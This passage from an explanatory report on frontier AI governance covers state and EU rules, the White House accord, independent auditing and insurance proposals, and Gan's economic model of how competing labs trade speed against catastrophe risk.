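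| New York's RAISE Act | The state can require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nobody can legally demand anything; six companies promised safety controls and audits | Signed September 2026 | None |

SB-53 makes a company's own promises legally enforceable, including those about models it uses only internally. The law could reward the vague language that earned low scores in the assessment, because a company that writes "we will pause" can be fined for breaking its promise, while one that writes "we may consider pausing" has promised almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

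In Europe, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Companies therefore have less freedom to set themselves easy standards. The fines are also much larger than California's. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, whereas California's maximum for one violation is less than half an hour's revenue. However, the GDPR has similar fines, and many app developers responded to it by adding a pop-up. Nobody yet knows whether the AI Act will be more effective.

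Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes it as four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and nothing about how fast the companies may develop AI. It could still help safety staff, who can now remind an executive that the company has agreed to an audit. Refusing one would embarrass the company somewhat, as the press has long threatened to do.

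### Auditors and insurers

An audit gives outsiders new information only if the auditor can see more than the company chooses to disclose. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors get secure access to confidential information, check whether a lab's safety claims are true and judge its practices against outside standards. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

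An auditor with that remit could examine governance records, interview staff and check how computing power was allocated. She could then find out two things that tests of a finished model would not reveal: what happened after two OpenAI employees emailed their concerns to executives, and whether a safety team had received its promised share of computing power.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest, which matches the best of current practice, for frontier developers generally. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information, depend less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

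Because models and software change constantly, an audit can be out of date within days. The researchers propose that each finding expire once its assumptions no longer hold. They would combine occasional in-depth reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a major release or incident. METR's staff inside Anthropic already have some of this access, but through an agreement with a single company, which chose them.

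A company might pick a lenient auditor, so Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the AI industry. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. They admit that the system could become a checkbox exercise, as other software rules have. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or insure against AI risks, so they might benefit if governments adopted the plan.

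An insurer that had to pay for damage would have a reason to charge careless companies more, or to refuse them cover until an auditor had checked their safeguards. A safety specialist could then tell her manager how much skipping a test would add to the premium.

Insurers have been asking governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want a quick answer either way, so that companies know what they are covered for. They also think governments should buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover for AI risks. This requirement would probably work best for moderate harms that happen often enough for insurers to estimate their cost. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set prices, and none could pay for the worst ones. A company with limited cover would still have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could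 pay itself.

### A model of competing labs

None of these measures limits how fast labs develop more capable models. Gan, an economist, built a mathematical model to show why labs might move faster than they would if they chose a pace together.

The model has three identical labs and covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. More capability research shortens the period, which leaves less time for the safety research that makes every later stage less dangerous.

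A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the future value of all three. Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

Suppose that if all three labs took one month longer, H would fall by 0.05. The probability would drop from 75% to about 73.7%. If one lab considers taking the extra month alone, it compares three things:

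1. Its own delay removes only a third of the hazard, about 0.017, because its rivals carry on. Better odds of survival raise the value of its business by about 1.7%.
2. Its future earnings arrive a month later, which costs it 0.25%.
3. Its rivals gain a month in the contest for commercial leadership, which costs it another 2.5%.

A lab that waited alone would give up 2.75% to gain 1.7%, so none would do it. If a rule made all three labs wait, each would be better off, gaining 5% and losing only 0.25%, because their relative positions would not change.

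In general, let V be the fall in H when every lab takes one more month, N the number of labs, r the monthly cost of waiting, κ the value of a head start in the contest, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. A common rule accepts the month if

V ≥ r

and a racing lab accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, the common rule permits any delay worth at least 0.25% a month, while a racing lab accepts only delays worth at least about 8.3% a month. The table shows the consequences.

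| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

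The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the value of a head start so that the model would produce that figure. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs raced this hard. It cannot show that real labs do, and these figures are not forecasts.

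The contest's share of the effect is also uncertain, because it depends on which of two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. The other cause is that labs ignore the damage their own speed could do to their rivals. If they took that into account first, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the improvement. Gan gives the average of the two shares, about 65%.

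The model's most important assumption is that extra time for research makes AI safer. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous AI models, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Amodei's case for slowing down now rests on a similar judgement. Anyone who thinks researchers would learn little in an extra year or two should reject both his case and the model's conclusion.

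Gan leaves out revenue earned during the takeoff period and harm to anyone outside the labs. Including revenue could change the results in either direction, because customers bring in money now but also take computing power away from research. Including harm to outsiders would make a slower pace look better for society but give no lab a new reason to choose it. In the model, each lab also picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so the model cannot represent the pauses of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in response to what they had found.

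If Gan's model is roughly right, Meta's commitment on computing power would do much less alone than the same limit applied to every lab. In the model, rival labs do not react when one lab slows a little from the starting point. If it slows a lot, they slow too, but by less.

In Gan's model, a lab's safety researchers make the world safer, but their employer uses part of the improvement to go faster. When every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall to about 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the probability to 63% if the labs kept to their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.
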